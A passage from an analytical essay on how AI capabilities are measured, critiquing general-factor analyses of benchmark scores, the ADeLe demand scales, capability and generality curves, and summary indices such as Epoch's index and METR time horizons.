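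There are too few models to support this account. If four benchmarks were unrelated, the scores of four models would still give a first component of roughly 60% on average, so the 64% for the last period is little evidence either way. With seven models, chance produces 64% only about one time in twenty, so the 92% and 80% in the middle periods are good evidence of a general factor. They are not good evidence of a decline, because a correlation of 0.90 among eight models is not statistically distinguishable from one of 0.73 among seven.

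Krakauer concedes that the last period is too small to test, but says a second dimension emerges in it. The reported size of the second component, 1.88, can't be right, because the components of four tests must add up to 4 and the first is already 2.56. The calculation seems to divide by three instead of four, and correcting that gives 1.41. Even with seven models, chance alone produces a second component larger than 1.5 one time in twenty.

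A real decline could also come from benchmarks becoming too easy, rather than from specialization. By late 2024, the best models were close to the maximum score on several older benchmarks. When most models get nearly everything right, the remaining differences are small and depend more on luck and badly written questions, which weakens the correlations. Selection may have similarly weakened the correlations among the Columbia students' scores.

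Krakauer attaches most importance to a change in the weights that make up the first component. When DeepSeek V3 was added to the sample, the component's direction turned by 6.4 degrees, far more than at most other steps. But that angle is still small. Its cosine, which measures how similar the two sets of weights are, is 0.994, so the old and new weights would rank the models in nearly the same order.

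### Why the remaining correlations are negative

Krakauer also looked for trade-offs hidden by the general factor. After Krakauer subtracted the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks, 7 of the 10 correlations between the residual scores were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer took this as a sign that models improve at one thing at the expense of another. However, the subtraction would make the average negative even if there were no trade-offs.

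Suppose that a first component gives equal weight to each of $K$ tests. Subtracting it then means subtracting each model's own average from each of its scores:

$$e_{ij} = z_{ij} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_{ik}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is model $i$'s standardized score on test $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is what remains of it. A model's remainders always add up to zero, because a model that is above its own average on some tests must be below it on others. A total that is zero for every model has no variance. But the variance of a total is also the sum of $K$ variances and $K(K-1)$ covariances. With equal weights, every remainder has the same variance $v$, so if their average correlation is $\bar r$,

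$$Kv + K(K-1)\,\bar r\, v = 0 \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \bar r = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

The formula gives −1 for two tests and −0.25 for five. The weights in Krakauer's component were almost equal, from 0.44 to 0.46, and the reported average of −0.24 almost matches the formula. We would get the same result if the five benchmarks all measured one ability with some random error.

Individual correlations far from −0.25 can still be informative. What remained of the MATH scores correlated at 0.59 with what remained of the GPQA Diamond scores. The same correlation was 0.53 for GSM8K and HumanEval, and −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. Krakauer sees two groups of abilities here, reasoning and the execution of routine steps.

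The groups may instead reflect how difficult the benchmarks are. Scores on school arithmetic and short programs rose early and then flattened, while scores on competition mathematics and graduate-level science rose later. This difference in timing alone could make the scores within each pair correlate.

These correlations concern only the tenth of the variance that the first component does not explain, and they are not evidence of a trade-off in the ordinary sense. When Krakauer removed only the effect of release date, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.47, so models that scored well on one for their release date usually scored well on the other.

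### Model size

The general factor could also be a proxy for model size. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, and larger models generally do better. Kearns (2025) argues for this explanation in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using data on 4,395 models and 19 kinds of question, from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. An ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests shared. Size predicted 47% of the variance in models' scores on that factor.

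Kearns proposed an alternative with two changes. First, each ability depends directly on size. If $n_j$ is the number of parameters in model $j$, its level on ability $k$ is

$$f_{kj} = w_k \log n_j + \text{error}$$

Second, Kearns replaced the share of correct answers, $b$, with

$$b' = \log\frac{b - c}{1 - b}$$

where $c$ is the share that a model would get right by guessing. This stretches the top of the scale, where percentages bunch together, much as the ability scale for children did.

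With both changes, the dominant factor disappeared. The three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, and Kearns concluded that the earlier general factor was an illusion produced by size.

The results don't support that conclusion. When Kearns used the stretched scale without including size, the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. So the stretched scale, rather than the inclusion of size, broke up the dominant factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the ordinary percentages, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. By the usual formula, this reduces the first component from about two-thirds of the variance to about half, which is still a large general factor.

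Size alone was also a poor predictor. Kearns used the lower scores on one kind of question, together with other information about the models, to predict the highest fifth of the scores. The average squared error was 3.6 when that information was size alone, 1.5 when it was principal components of the other 18 scores, and 1.2 with Kearns's alternative, though the difference between the last two could be due to chance. A model's scores on other tests therefore contain a lot of information that its size does not.

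Kearns's more important finding may be that the number of factors depends on the scale. The same models and questions give one dominant factor when we use percentages and at least two large factors when we use the stretched scale. To choose between these results, we would need to know on which scale equal steps represent equal differences in ability, and nobody has established a unit of ability that holds for all models.

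### What might cause the general factor

Burnham describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look about the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, so developers who raise it improve performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that developers must improve individually, and they do so because customers want all of them.

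The amount of computation used in training is an obvious cause of differences between models, but its effect doesn't show whether they have one general capacity. More computation might increase such a capacity, or it might improve many separate abilities at once.

Shared training data is a less straightforward explanation. Most language models learn from much of the same text, but their scores can correlate only because of differences between the models, such as in the amount or quality of their data. A model trained on more good text will score higher on tests of medicine, law and history, even if it has no greater general capacity. This resembles Thomson's model of *g*, with pieces of text in place of his small mental processes. Differences in training data could easily explain why the knowledge tests in the study by Ilić and Gignac correlated almost perfectly, but they less obviously explain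 why knowledge correlates with programming.

Developers also optimize for the same benchmarks because they know which scores customers and journalists will look at. A rich company can pay to train its models for all of these benchmarks, and the scores would then correlate because they all depend partly on the company's wealth.

Anthropic concentrated on programming, but this did not make its Claude models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham counts this as weak evidence for the contingent world, and thinks developers' heavy spending on specialized training material may be stronger evidence. If every improvement spread to everything else, developers would have less reason to buy material for each industry separately. But they might also buy it because practice in one field helps in others.

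The best evidence for a common capacity comes from early language models. Developers trained them only to predict the next piece of ordinary web text, but the models overtook specialized programs on many language tasks. Something they learned from prediction was evidently useful for a wide range of tasks. That could be one capacity or many skills that support one another, as in the mutualism theory of *g*.

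Burnham suggests separating these explanations by checking whether an unusual benchmark that models have not practiced correlates with the general factor. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual for a model. The clinical tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted may come close to such a benchmark, and their correlation of 0.86 with standard benchmarks favors the deep world. However, the sample was ten models, so the true correlation could be as low as 0.50, and the comparison did not adjust for model size or release date.

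An experiment would be more informative than another correlation. AI researchers, unlike psychologists, can make exact copies of a test-taker. They could train one copy of a model only on mathematics and another only on programming, then test both on all the benchmarks. If the gains extended to many other subjects, the case for a common capacity would be much stronger. If each copy improved only in the subject it was trained on, the general factor would probably be due to developers' budgets and choices.

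For now, the causal claim is no better supported for AI models than for people. The summary claim has more support, because a few dimensions can predict results on tasks outside the original tests. Kearns describes work by Yangjun Ruan and others, who reduced the scores of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three components, the first of which accounted for about 80% of the variance. They then used these components to predict, from the results of weaker models, how stronger models would do on other, more complex tasks. These predictions were more accurate than those based on the amount of computation or the number of parameters.

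### Zhou's objection

The computer scientist Lexin Zhou rejects this approach in *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It*, a 2026 essay by the ADeLe Team, which has developed its own method of measuring AI abilities. Researchers generally agree that language models have *jagged* abilities, meaning they are excellent at some tasks and surprisingly bad at others. Zhou's team says it is inconsistent to accept this and also hold that models have only one to three underlying capabilities.

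We can test the objection against the strongest recent result, in which a single factor explains 75% of the variance across ten benchmarks. The other 25% is specific to each benchmark and has a standard deviation of 0.5, the square root of 0.25. If these specific parts are independent and follow a bell curve, a typical model's best and worst results will be about 1.5 standard deviations apart. An average model might beat 78% of the others on its best benchmark and only 22% on its worst. So models can be quite uneven even when one factor explains most of the variance, just as one agent usually does not dominate another even when abilities correlate strongly.

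People also usually call a model jagged because its strengths and weaknesses look strange next to a human's, whereas factor analysis measures how models differ from one another. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on chemistry and 5, 6 and 7 on following a line through a tangle. The two tests correlate perfectly and one factor accounts for all of the variance, even though all three models are extremely uneven by human standards.

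A weakness that most models share can be very large without weakening the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues report a real case in which people solved about 81% of the picture puzzles but only about 44% of a version made of letters and symbols, while models generally did better with text than with pictures.

The charge of inconsistency therefore holds only against someone who takes the factors to be a complete list of what models can do. The ADeLe Team's better argument against that reading is that factor analysis misses any ability that all the models of one generation have or lack, just as *g* leaves out abilities that everyone has. Because models change so quickly, the ability to solve competition mathematics could appear as a factor when only some models had it and disappear once they all did.

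The team adds that the tests are too narrow. Psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests for people, while Burnham's benchmarks, for example, were mostly about reasoning and mathematics. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the general factor covers everything models do. Burnham's set was still more varied than most, and its first component explained only about half the variance, compared with 90% for Krakauer's five benchmarks. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and methods, but adding more kinds of task would probably lower the first component's share further.

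## Measuring one agent without a comparison population

A general factor describes how the members of a group differ, so it can change when the group changes. A high jumper's best result is the greatest height the jumper clears, and it doesn't depend on who else competes. Two research projects have tried to measure mental abilities more like high jumps, by placing tasks on scales of difficulty and finding out how far up an agent succeeds. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo worked on both projects.

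### Capability and generality

In 2021 Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed describing an agent by its *agent characteristic curve*, which shows the share of tasks it solves at each level of difficulty. If $\psi(h)$ is the share it solves at difficulty $h$, its *capability* is the area under the curve:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond has a capability of 5. So does an agent that solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 10, because half of 10 is 5. To tell such agents apart, one can weight each success by its difficulty:

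$$M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

For a given capability, $M$ is smallest when all the successes are at the easy end, and it then equals $\Psi^2/2$. The *spread* $S$ depends on how far $M$ exceeds this minimum, and *generality* $\Gamma$ is the reciprocal of spread:

$$S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2} \qquad\qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

For the agent that solves everything up to 5, $M$ is 12.5 and the spread is $\sqrt{25 - 25} = 0$, so its generality is infinite. For the agent that solves half of everything up to 10, $M$ is 25 and the spread is $\sqrt{50 - 25} = 5$, so its generality is 0.2. Here they are with two other agents of the same capability.

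| What the agent solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing beyond | 5 | 0 | infinite |
| Arithmetic up to 8, vocabulary up to 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Half of everything up to 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Nothing up to 5, everything from 5 to 10 | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

Suppose half the tasks at every difficulty are arithmetic and half are vocabulary. The agent that is good at arithmetic then has a capability of 5, the average of its limits of 8 on arithmetic and 2 on vocabulary. $2M$ is the average of the squares of these limits, 34, so the squared spread is 34 − 25 = 9. The average of the squares minus the square of the average is the variance, so the spread is the standard deviation of the agent's limits on different kinds of task. Capability and spread are therefore the average and the unevenness of an ability profile, provided that all the abilities are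 on one scale of difficulty.

If two agents both have zero spread, the one with more capability solves everything the other solves and more. A ladder of intelligence would therefore exist if every agent were perfectly general, meaning it had zero spread, and tasks had the same order of difficulty for all agents. When agents have a large spread, capability is only an average, and it can rank one agent above another that is better at half the tasks.

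The curve also doesn't show why an agent is uneven. An agent that solves all the arithmetic up to 10 and no vocabulary has the same curve as one that solves a random half of each. A researcher still has to sort the tasks by kind to tell a specialist from an erratic generalist.

### People, rats and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied these measures to a wide range of existing and new data. They rescaled generality to run from −1 to 1 to compare agents with different capabilities. A score of 1 means the agent solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. An agent for which difficulty makes no difference typically scores 0, and a score of −1 means the agent solves only the hardest tasks. The last column of the table shows how strongly generality correlated with capability.

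| Test | Agents | Difficulty taken from | Average generality | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | features of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | complexity of the series | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Recognizing objects | people, macaques, 6 neural networks | distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Remembering odors | 10 rats | number of odors | 0.28 | 0.16 |
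| Physical problems | 53 orangutans | ranks within the group | 0.74 | 0.13 |

Most of the correlations are low, so an agent's capability is a poor guide to its generality. The correlation for object recognition may be high only because the test covered a narrow range of difficulty. An agent with high capability on such a test gets nearly everything right, which makes it look general too.

The letter series are a clear example of how capability and generality can differ. The task is to continue a series such as a, c, e, g. Two of the programs looked for regular steps through the alphabet. They had high capability because they solved some very hard series of this kind, but they were less general than most of the people because they failed simple series that followed another rule. But in a different test, in which agents had to learn from rewards, simple learning programs had about the same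 capability as people and were more general.

This kind of analysis differs from factor analysis, as the maze results show. No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance in people's results, so there was hardly any general factor. Yet some of the 496 people were very general, in that they solved nearly all the mazes up to some difficulty and few beyond it. About 13% had generality below zero, meaning they tended to do worse on the easier mazes.

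The number of odors to remember made surprisingly little difference to the rats' performance. Researchers usually score this test by counting how many odors a rat gets right before its first mistake, as if its memory could hold only a certain number. The rats' performance curves fell too gradually to fit that description well.

The table does not show that orangutans are more general than people, because the researchers had no independent measure of how hard the orangutans' problems were. They used ranks instead. Outscoring a tenth of the group on a problem counted as an easy task, and outscoring half counted as a harder one. An orangutan that does the harder task has also done the easier one, so its success can never rise with difficulty. This raises the orangutans' measured generality. Ranking also requires the comparison population that the method was supposed to avoid.

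Spearman thought that *g* was weaker among abler people, an idea called the law of diminishing returns. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues looked for a similar pattern and mostly didn't find it, as generality rarely fell when capability rose. This doesn't refute Spearman, because his law is about correlations within groups, not the curves of individuals.

### The choice of difficulty

The results depend on how one measures difficulty. The clearest evidence comes from 419 programs that sorted iris flowers into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. Two analyses used the same answers from these programs but different measures of a flower's difficulty. The first counted how many of the ten flowers most like it belonged to another species, and the second counted how many tests a decision tree needed to classify it. In the first analysis, the most capable program was a neural network,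 and more capable programs tended to be less general (a correlation of −0.32). In the second, the most capable was a linear discriminant, a much simpler kind of program, and the correlation between capability and generality was 0.11.

Even if everyone agreed on the order of difficulty, the size of the steps would affect which agent counts as more general. Suppose one agent can solve arithmetic tasks up to difficulty 1 and vocabulary tasks up to difficulty 3, and another can solve them up to 7 and 8. Their spreads are 1 and 0.5, so the second agent is more general. If we square the difficulties, which keeps all the tasks in the same order, the limits become 1 and 9 for the first agent and 49 and 64 for the second. The spreads are now 4 and 7.5, so the first agent is more general. Only a spread of zero, which means perfect generality, stays the same under every change of scale.

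Capability also still depends on how the tasks are weighted. If three-quarters of the tasks were vocabulary, the agent with limits of 8 and 2 would have a capability of 3.5 instead of 5. So the method removes the need for other agents but still depends on the choice of tasks, which is what Chilson and Schwitzgebel objected to. For example, a chess program tested only on chess problems could be rated perfectly general.

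### Generality in place of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want AI researchers to stop trying to measure intelligence and to measure generality instead. They find three assumptions behind claims that a model is intelligent:

- Generality: a good system should do well on many kinds of task.
- Stability: some fixed set of tasks is the right test.
- Realism: intelligence is a real property of the system that explains its success.

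They keep only the first. An engineer can try to build a robot that plays handball, badminton and polo without believing that these sports are a definitive test of anything, or that a robot has some amount of "athletic intelligence". This seems right, and it means giving up the causal claim while still caring about how broad a system's abilities are.

Their evidence against intelligence tests is less convincing. They show that models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, follow a different trend from scores on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. But people may vote for an answer because they like its style. In Ilić and Gignac's much larger sample, scores on all 12 tests correlated positively with one another.

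Dhar and colleagues also define generality in two incompatible ways. They first define it as an agent's average performance over all the tasks in its environment. If those tasks are evenly spaced in difficulty from 0 to 10, an agent that solves everything up to 5 and an agent that solves half the tasks at every difficulty both average 50%, so the two are equally general. Dhar and colleagues later define generality as the reciprocal of spread, and by that definition the two agents should differ greatly. They changed the definition for a good reason, because an average can't distinguish an agent that fails on trivial tasks from one that fails only on the hardest.

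However, their formula for spread is not the one from 2021, although they present it as following that work:

$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h - \bar h)^2\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

where $\bar h$ is the average difficulty of the tasks the agent solves. This measures how far apart an agent's successes are, so it penalizes agents for being able to do more. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 1 gets a generality of 3.5, and one that solves everything up to 10 gets 0.11. An agent that solves only tasks between 9 and 10 also gets 3.5, although it fails at everything easy. The 2021 formula would avoid these results, so the mistake doesn't refute their general argument.

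A deeper problem is that giving up stability is harder than they suggest. Both of their definitions need a rule for how often each kind of task occurs. They also offer a theorem that learning many tasks together gives a stronger guarantee about performance on new ones, but it assumes the new tasks come from the same source as the old. Someone has to choose that source, and the choice has much the same effect as fixing a list of tasks.

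### Eighteen scales of demand

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", rates the difficulty of each question on 18 scales instead of one. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced it in a 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. They rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, then gave the questions to 15 language models, from OpenAI's very weak Babbage-002 to o1, one of the strongest models of 2024.

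Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people think. Five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person, both of which make a question harder without requiring more ability. A separate number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A question belongs at level $l$ if a random group of $10^l$ people would contain someone who could answer it at least 95% of the time, and a group a tenth as large would not. That is about one person in 4 for level 1, one in 330 for level 3 and one in 33,000 for level 5. The researchers used this definition as a rule of thumb when they wrote a description of each level with three sample questions, and did not actually test groups of 100,000 people. For knowledge,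 levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, college and graduate school.

A language model, GPT-4o, did the rating. For each question and each scale, it received the descriptions of the levels and an instruction to reason step by step before choosing a number from 0 to 5. One of the questions was a medical calculation about a 58-year-old man. GPT-4o rated its demands as follows:

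| Level | Demands of the medical question |
|---|---|
| 5 | applied science (which includes medicine) |
| 4 | natural science |
| 3 | verbal comprehension, logical reasoning, unusualness |
| 2 | attention, finding relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, formal science, length |
| 1 | verbal expression, knowing what one doesn't know |
| 0 | abstraction, modeling other minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, social science |

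Most of this is plausible, but the rating of 5 may be too high. Rich countries have about one doctor for every 300 people, so a calculation that most doctors could do would belong at level 3. A 5 is right only if roughly 99 doctors in 100 could not do it.

Ratings like these can reveal what a benchmark tests before any model takes it. Zhou and colleagues found that questions from a civil service exam, which are supposed to measure logical reasoning, also require considerable use of several other abilities. A low score therefore doesn't show that a model is bad at logic. The questions in three benchmarks of reasoning about time covered too narrow a range of difficulty to separate good models from very good ones.

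### Reading an ability from a curve

To find a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues plot the share of questions it answers correctly at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve. They define ability as the area under this curve, as the 2021 work did for capability. If the model gets nearly all the easiest questions right, the area is about equal to the level at which it has a 50% chance of success.

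A question counts toward a scale only if none of its other demands is higher. The medical question therefore counts only toward applied science, at level 5. It can't be used to measure quantitative reasoning at level 2, because a model that failed it might have failed for lack of medical knowledge.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It got 62% of the relevant questions right, but that percentage depends on the mix of questions. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would bring it below 40%, while the share correct at each level, and therefore the ability, would stay the same. This is an advantage over an ordinary benchmark score. Measuring ability this way also avoids the problem Zhou raised with factor analysis, because an ability that every model has in full still shows up as a high level.

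But the measured ability still depends partly on the questions. Suppose the level 4 science questions in one collection also require level 4 logic, while those in another require hardly any logic. A model that is weak at logic would seem to know less science if tested on the first collection. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that correlations between the demands can affect the curves.

The highest ability scores are also partly guesswork. The scale stops at "5 or more", and the collection has few good questions at that level, but the best models still got many of them right. To make the curve come down, the researchers added an imaginary result of 0% at level 20 and gave it half of the total weight in the fit. Some of the strongest models end up with scores well above 5, which reflect this assumption as much as the models' answers. The assumption would matter even more for the models of late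 2026, which are far stronger than o1.

Across the 15 profiles, larger models scored higher mainly on knowledge, while models trained to reason at length did better on logic and quantities. Reasoning models were also better at modeling other minds, which surprised the researchers, though only about 300 questions tested this.

### Predicting success on new questions

If the ratings capture what makes questions hard, they should help predict which new questions a model will get right. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a *random forest*, a program that combines the outputs of many decision trees, to predict success from a question's 18 ratings and its guessability. They compared it with a random forest that used averages of numbers representing the question's words, and with a small Llama model they trained to predict success from the full text.

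The table shows how often each method gave a question that the model got right a better chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The last two rows show the results when Zhou and colleagues used only some of the ratings.

| Method | New questions from known tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Llama reading the text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
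| Averages of words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Six of the ratings | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Unusualness, length and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The ratings did best on benchmarks that the predictor had never seen, where prediction is hardest. Their probabilities were also more accurate, and on new benchmarks they were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the Llama model. Success was harder to predict for reasoning models. For o1, the prediction score fell from 0.85 on known tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks.

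These results support the ratings more than the list of 18 scales. Six ratings did almost as well as all 19 on new benchmarks. Unusualness, length and guessability, none of which is a cognitive ability, provided about 70% of the improvement over guessing on known tasks. Much of what made these questions hard for models therefore had little to do with the abilities the benchmarks were supposed to measure.

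The random forest doesn't use the ability profiles, because it learns directly from the model's past answers. To test the profiles, Zhou and colleagues tried a simple formula. For each scale, it converts the gap between a model's ability and a question's demand into a chance of success, using the same curve that Tan and colleagues used to score children. The medical question demands level 4 natural science and the large Llama model has an ability of 4.3, so on that scale alone its chance of success would be 57%. The formula then averages the chances for all the scales, together with the chance of guessing the answer.

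Averaging the chances for each ability is strange if a question requires every ability on the list. In an example from the preprint, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. Its chances of meeting the four demands are 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Zhou and colleagues predict failure, because the system's second ability is too low. But the geometric mean of the four chances is 52%. If the system had to meet all four demands and the chances were independent, its chance of success would be their product, 7%.

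The best version of the formula scored 0.76, well above guessing but below the random forest's 0.84 on known tasks. The profiles therefore contain useful information about what a model can do, but they leave out much of what can be learned from its past answers.

### Who chose the scales

Zhou and colleagues chose the 18 scales themselves rather than deriving them from data. They started with a list of 14 abilities that Hernández-Orallo and a colleague had drawn up in 2019, using theories of human intelligence, a textbook on animal cognition and topics in AI research. They dropped the abilities that don't apply to text, such as processing sounds, divided some of the others after several rounds of discussion, and added the scales for knowledge, length and unusualness. They say the list is not final and accept that every such list reflects a culture.

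They did compare the 18 scales with two other ways of classifying questions. One was Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to grade tasks from recalling facts to evaluating arguments, and the other sorted tasks by what people ask chatbots to do. With the simple formula, these scored about 0.70 and 0.67, against 0.76 for the 18 scales. But neither is a detailed list of abilities, so the comparison doesn't show that the 18 scales are better than another list of similar length.

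The scales also overlap somewhat. Most correlations between them were low or moderate, but two, both involving abstraction, were above 0.8. Zhou and colleagues reply that two scales are distinct if a question could be high on one and low on the other, even if few existing questions are. This is reasonable, since people rarely write questions to isolate a single ability.

But these are correlations between the demands of questions, not between the abilities of models. Running and swimming make different demands, yet people who are good at one may also tend to be good at the other. Likewise, questions could require 18 different abilities even if models with more of one always had more of the rest. In the study, the oldest models had low abilities and the newest generally had the highest. ADeLe is therefore compatible with a general factor across AI models, and a researcher could look for one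 in the profiles.

### The reliability of the ratings

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated a sample of 900 questions, 50 for each scale, with three people per question. They discussed their larger disagreements and settled on a final rating. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index that is 1 if the ratings are identical and 0 if they are as scattered as random ones. GPT-4o's agreement with the final human ratings averaged 0.86, and the raters' agreement with one another before the discussion averaged 0.83.

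The raters agreed less closely than an index of 0.86 suggests. On a six-level scale, it corresponds to a typical disagreement of roughly one level, and one level is supposed to mean a tenfold difference in how many people could answer. The five raters also co-wrote the study, so they knew what the scales were meant to capture, and independent raters might agree less. Some of the questions were also beyond the raters' expertise.

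Of the 15 models tested, GPT-4o's success was the easiest to predict. This may be because the researchers removed questions when two automatic graders disagreed about whether GPT-4o's answer was correct, which left questions with clearer results for that model. GPT-4o also rated the questions' difficulty, and its ratings could have reflected what it found difficult itself. That explanation is less likely, because the method that used only averages of words also predicted GPT-4o best and didn't depend on its ratings.

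Other researchers can reuse the ratings without repeating this work. *Scales++* (2025) applies 16 of the scales, again with GPT-4o as the rater, to pick small sets of questions that can represent a whole benchmark. It treats a rating as a measure of how much an ability contributes to success, which is not quite the same as how much of the ability a question requires. For example, adding two small numbers depends entirely on arithmetic but requires very little skill at it.

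### Human difficulty as a yardstick

ADeLe's levels are absolute in the sense that adding another AI model doesn't change them, but they are still defined relative to a human population. This shared reference makes the scales comparable with one another. If a model reaches level 4 in history and level 3 in logic, it can answer history questions that about one person in 3,300 can answer, and logic questions that one in 330 can. The profile would look different if history were a more popular subject.

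A scale of human difficulty is useful for predicting a machine's success only if roughly the same things are hard for the machine. Zhou and colleagues looked at the questions on which each demand was at least as high as any other, and found that models did worse as the demand rose on every scale but spatial reasoning, 17 of the 18. Even on those 17, people and models may agree only within the kinds of question that benchmarks contain. Tan and colleagues found much weaker agreement between models and young children.

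Difficulty for humans also stops working as a measure for the hardest problems. The researchers plan to add levels from 5 to 10, but level 10 would refer to a group of ten billion people, more than are alive. AI systems have now solved mathematical problems that no person had solved, and nobody knows how rare the ability to solve them is among humans. To rank such problems, researchers would need a measure of difficulty based on the problems themselves, such as how much computation a solution requires.

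The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, avoids this problem by stopping at the human level. Its AI Capability Indicators, first published in June 2025, have nine scales, including language, creativity, vision and manipulating objects. Each has five levels, and the fifth represents the full range of human ability in that area. Experts assign the levels by judgment instead of fitting curves, and at first they put the most advanced systems at level 2 or 3 on every scale. Nine ratings are easier for a government to use than 18 curves. But each scale still ranks systems in a single order, so a system that has some level 4 skills and lacks some level 2 skills doesn't fit any level.

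Neither set of scales would work for a crow, because ADeLe covers only written questions and the difficulty of a task for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for other animals. Most adults would find it easy to bend a wire into a hook and very hard to tell 30 odors apart, while the reverse would be true for a rat. The 2021 approach is more promising for animals because it bases difficulty on the task itself, such as the number of things to remember. Even this works best within one species and one kind of task. Remembering 30 odors may be a very different problem for a rat from remembering 30 hiding places, and both may be different again for a bird that stores food.

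## What single measures of AI show and what they hide

An ability profile with 18 entries is hard to fit into a headline or a law, so developers, investors and governments mostly track AI with single numbers. Some combine benchmark scores. Others measure the length of task a model can finish, its average across a fixed list of abilities, or how well it predicts text (*perplexity*).

### Benchmark indices

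The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, which averages scores on several benchmarks. The average is easy to understand, but the firm has to replace benchmarks that models have mastered, and scores from before and after a change are not directly comparable. The index reached version 5 in October 2026.

The Epoch Capabilities Index links old benchmarks to new ones instead. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It gives each model a single number for capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which sets how fast scores rise with capability. Leaving aside points for guessing, a model's expected score follows the curve that Tan and colleagues used to score children, except that the gap between capability and difficulty is multiplied by the slope.

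Suppose that an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a newer model scores 88%. On a hard benchmark, the newer model scores 50% and the newest scores 73%. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, the newer model is 2 units above the old one and the newest is 1 unit above the newer one, so the newest is 3 units above the old one even though the two have no test in common. Ho and colleagues linked about 40 benchmarks and 200 models in this way.

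The index is well suited to tracking progress over years, since most benchmarks are informative for only a short time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling of the pace within two or three months. Summary numbers may also help with forecasting. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that first predict a summary number, such as the first principal component, and then convert it into a score on a particular benchmark.

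Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number per model is an oversimplification, and that developers can train for particular benchmarks. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that the size of a gap is also hard to interpret, because a small difference in score might mean a large difference in what a model can do. Epoch's curve does have a unit, but it measures success on benchmarks, and nobody knows how that relates to what a model can do outside them.

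### Time horizons

The evaluator METR uses a unit that anyone can understand, the hour. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. Then it fits a curve for the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

A model's *time horizon*, $h$, is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. If that pace continued, horizons would grow about tenfold in a year, to nearly seven working weeks. No other measure gives such a concrete forecast, but checking it would require tasks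 that take people weeks.

Two models with the same horizon can differ in how reliable they are on shorter tasks, depending on $k$. With a horizon of 16 hours, a model with a $k$ of 1 succeeds 80% of the time on 4-hour tasks, while a model with a $k$ of 0.5 reaches 80% only on 1-hour tasks. An employer who can tolerate few failures would care more about this difference than about the horizon.

METR's longer tasks also tended to be harder in other ways. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out that the short tasks tended to be easy, such as searching the web, while the long ones required programming skill and specialist knowledge. A model could therefore reach a longer time horizon by learning more about machine learning, without getting better at working for a long time.

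### An average over ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, the hierarchy behind most IQ tests, and gives each a weight of 10%.

| Ability | Maximum | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 10 | 6 | 10 |
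| Mathematics | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 10 | 2 | 4 |
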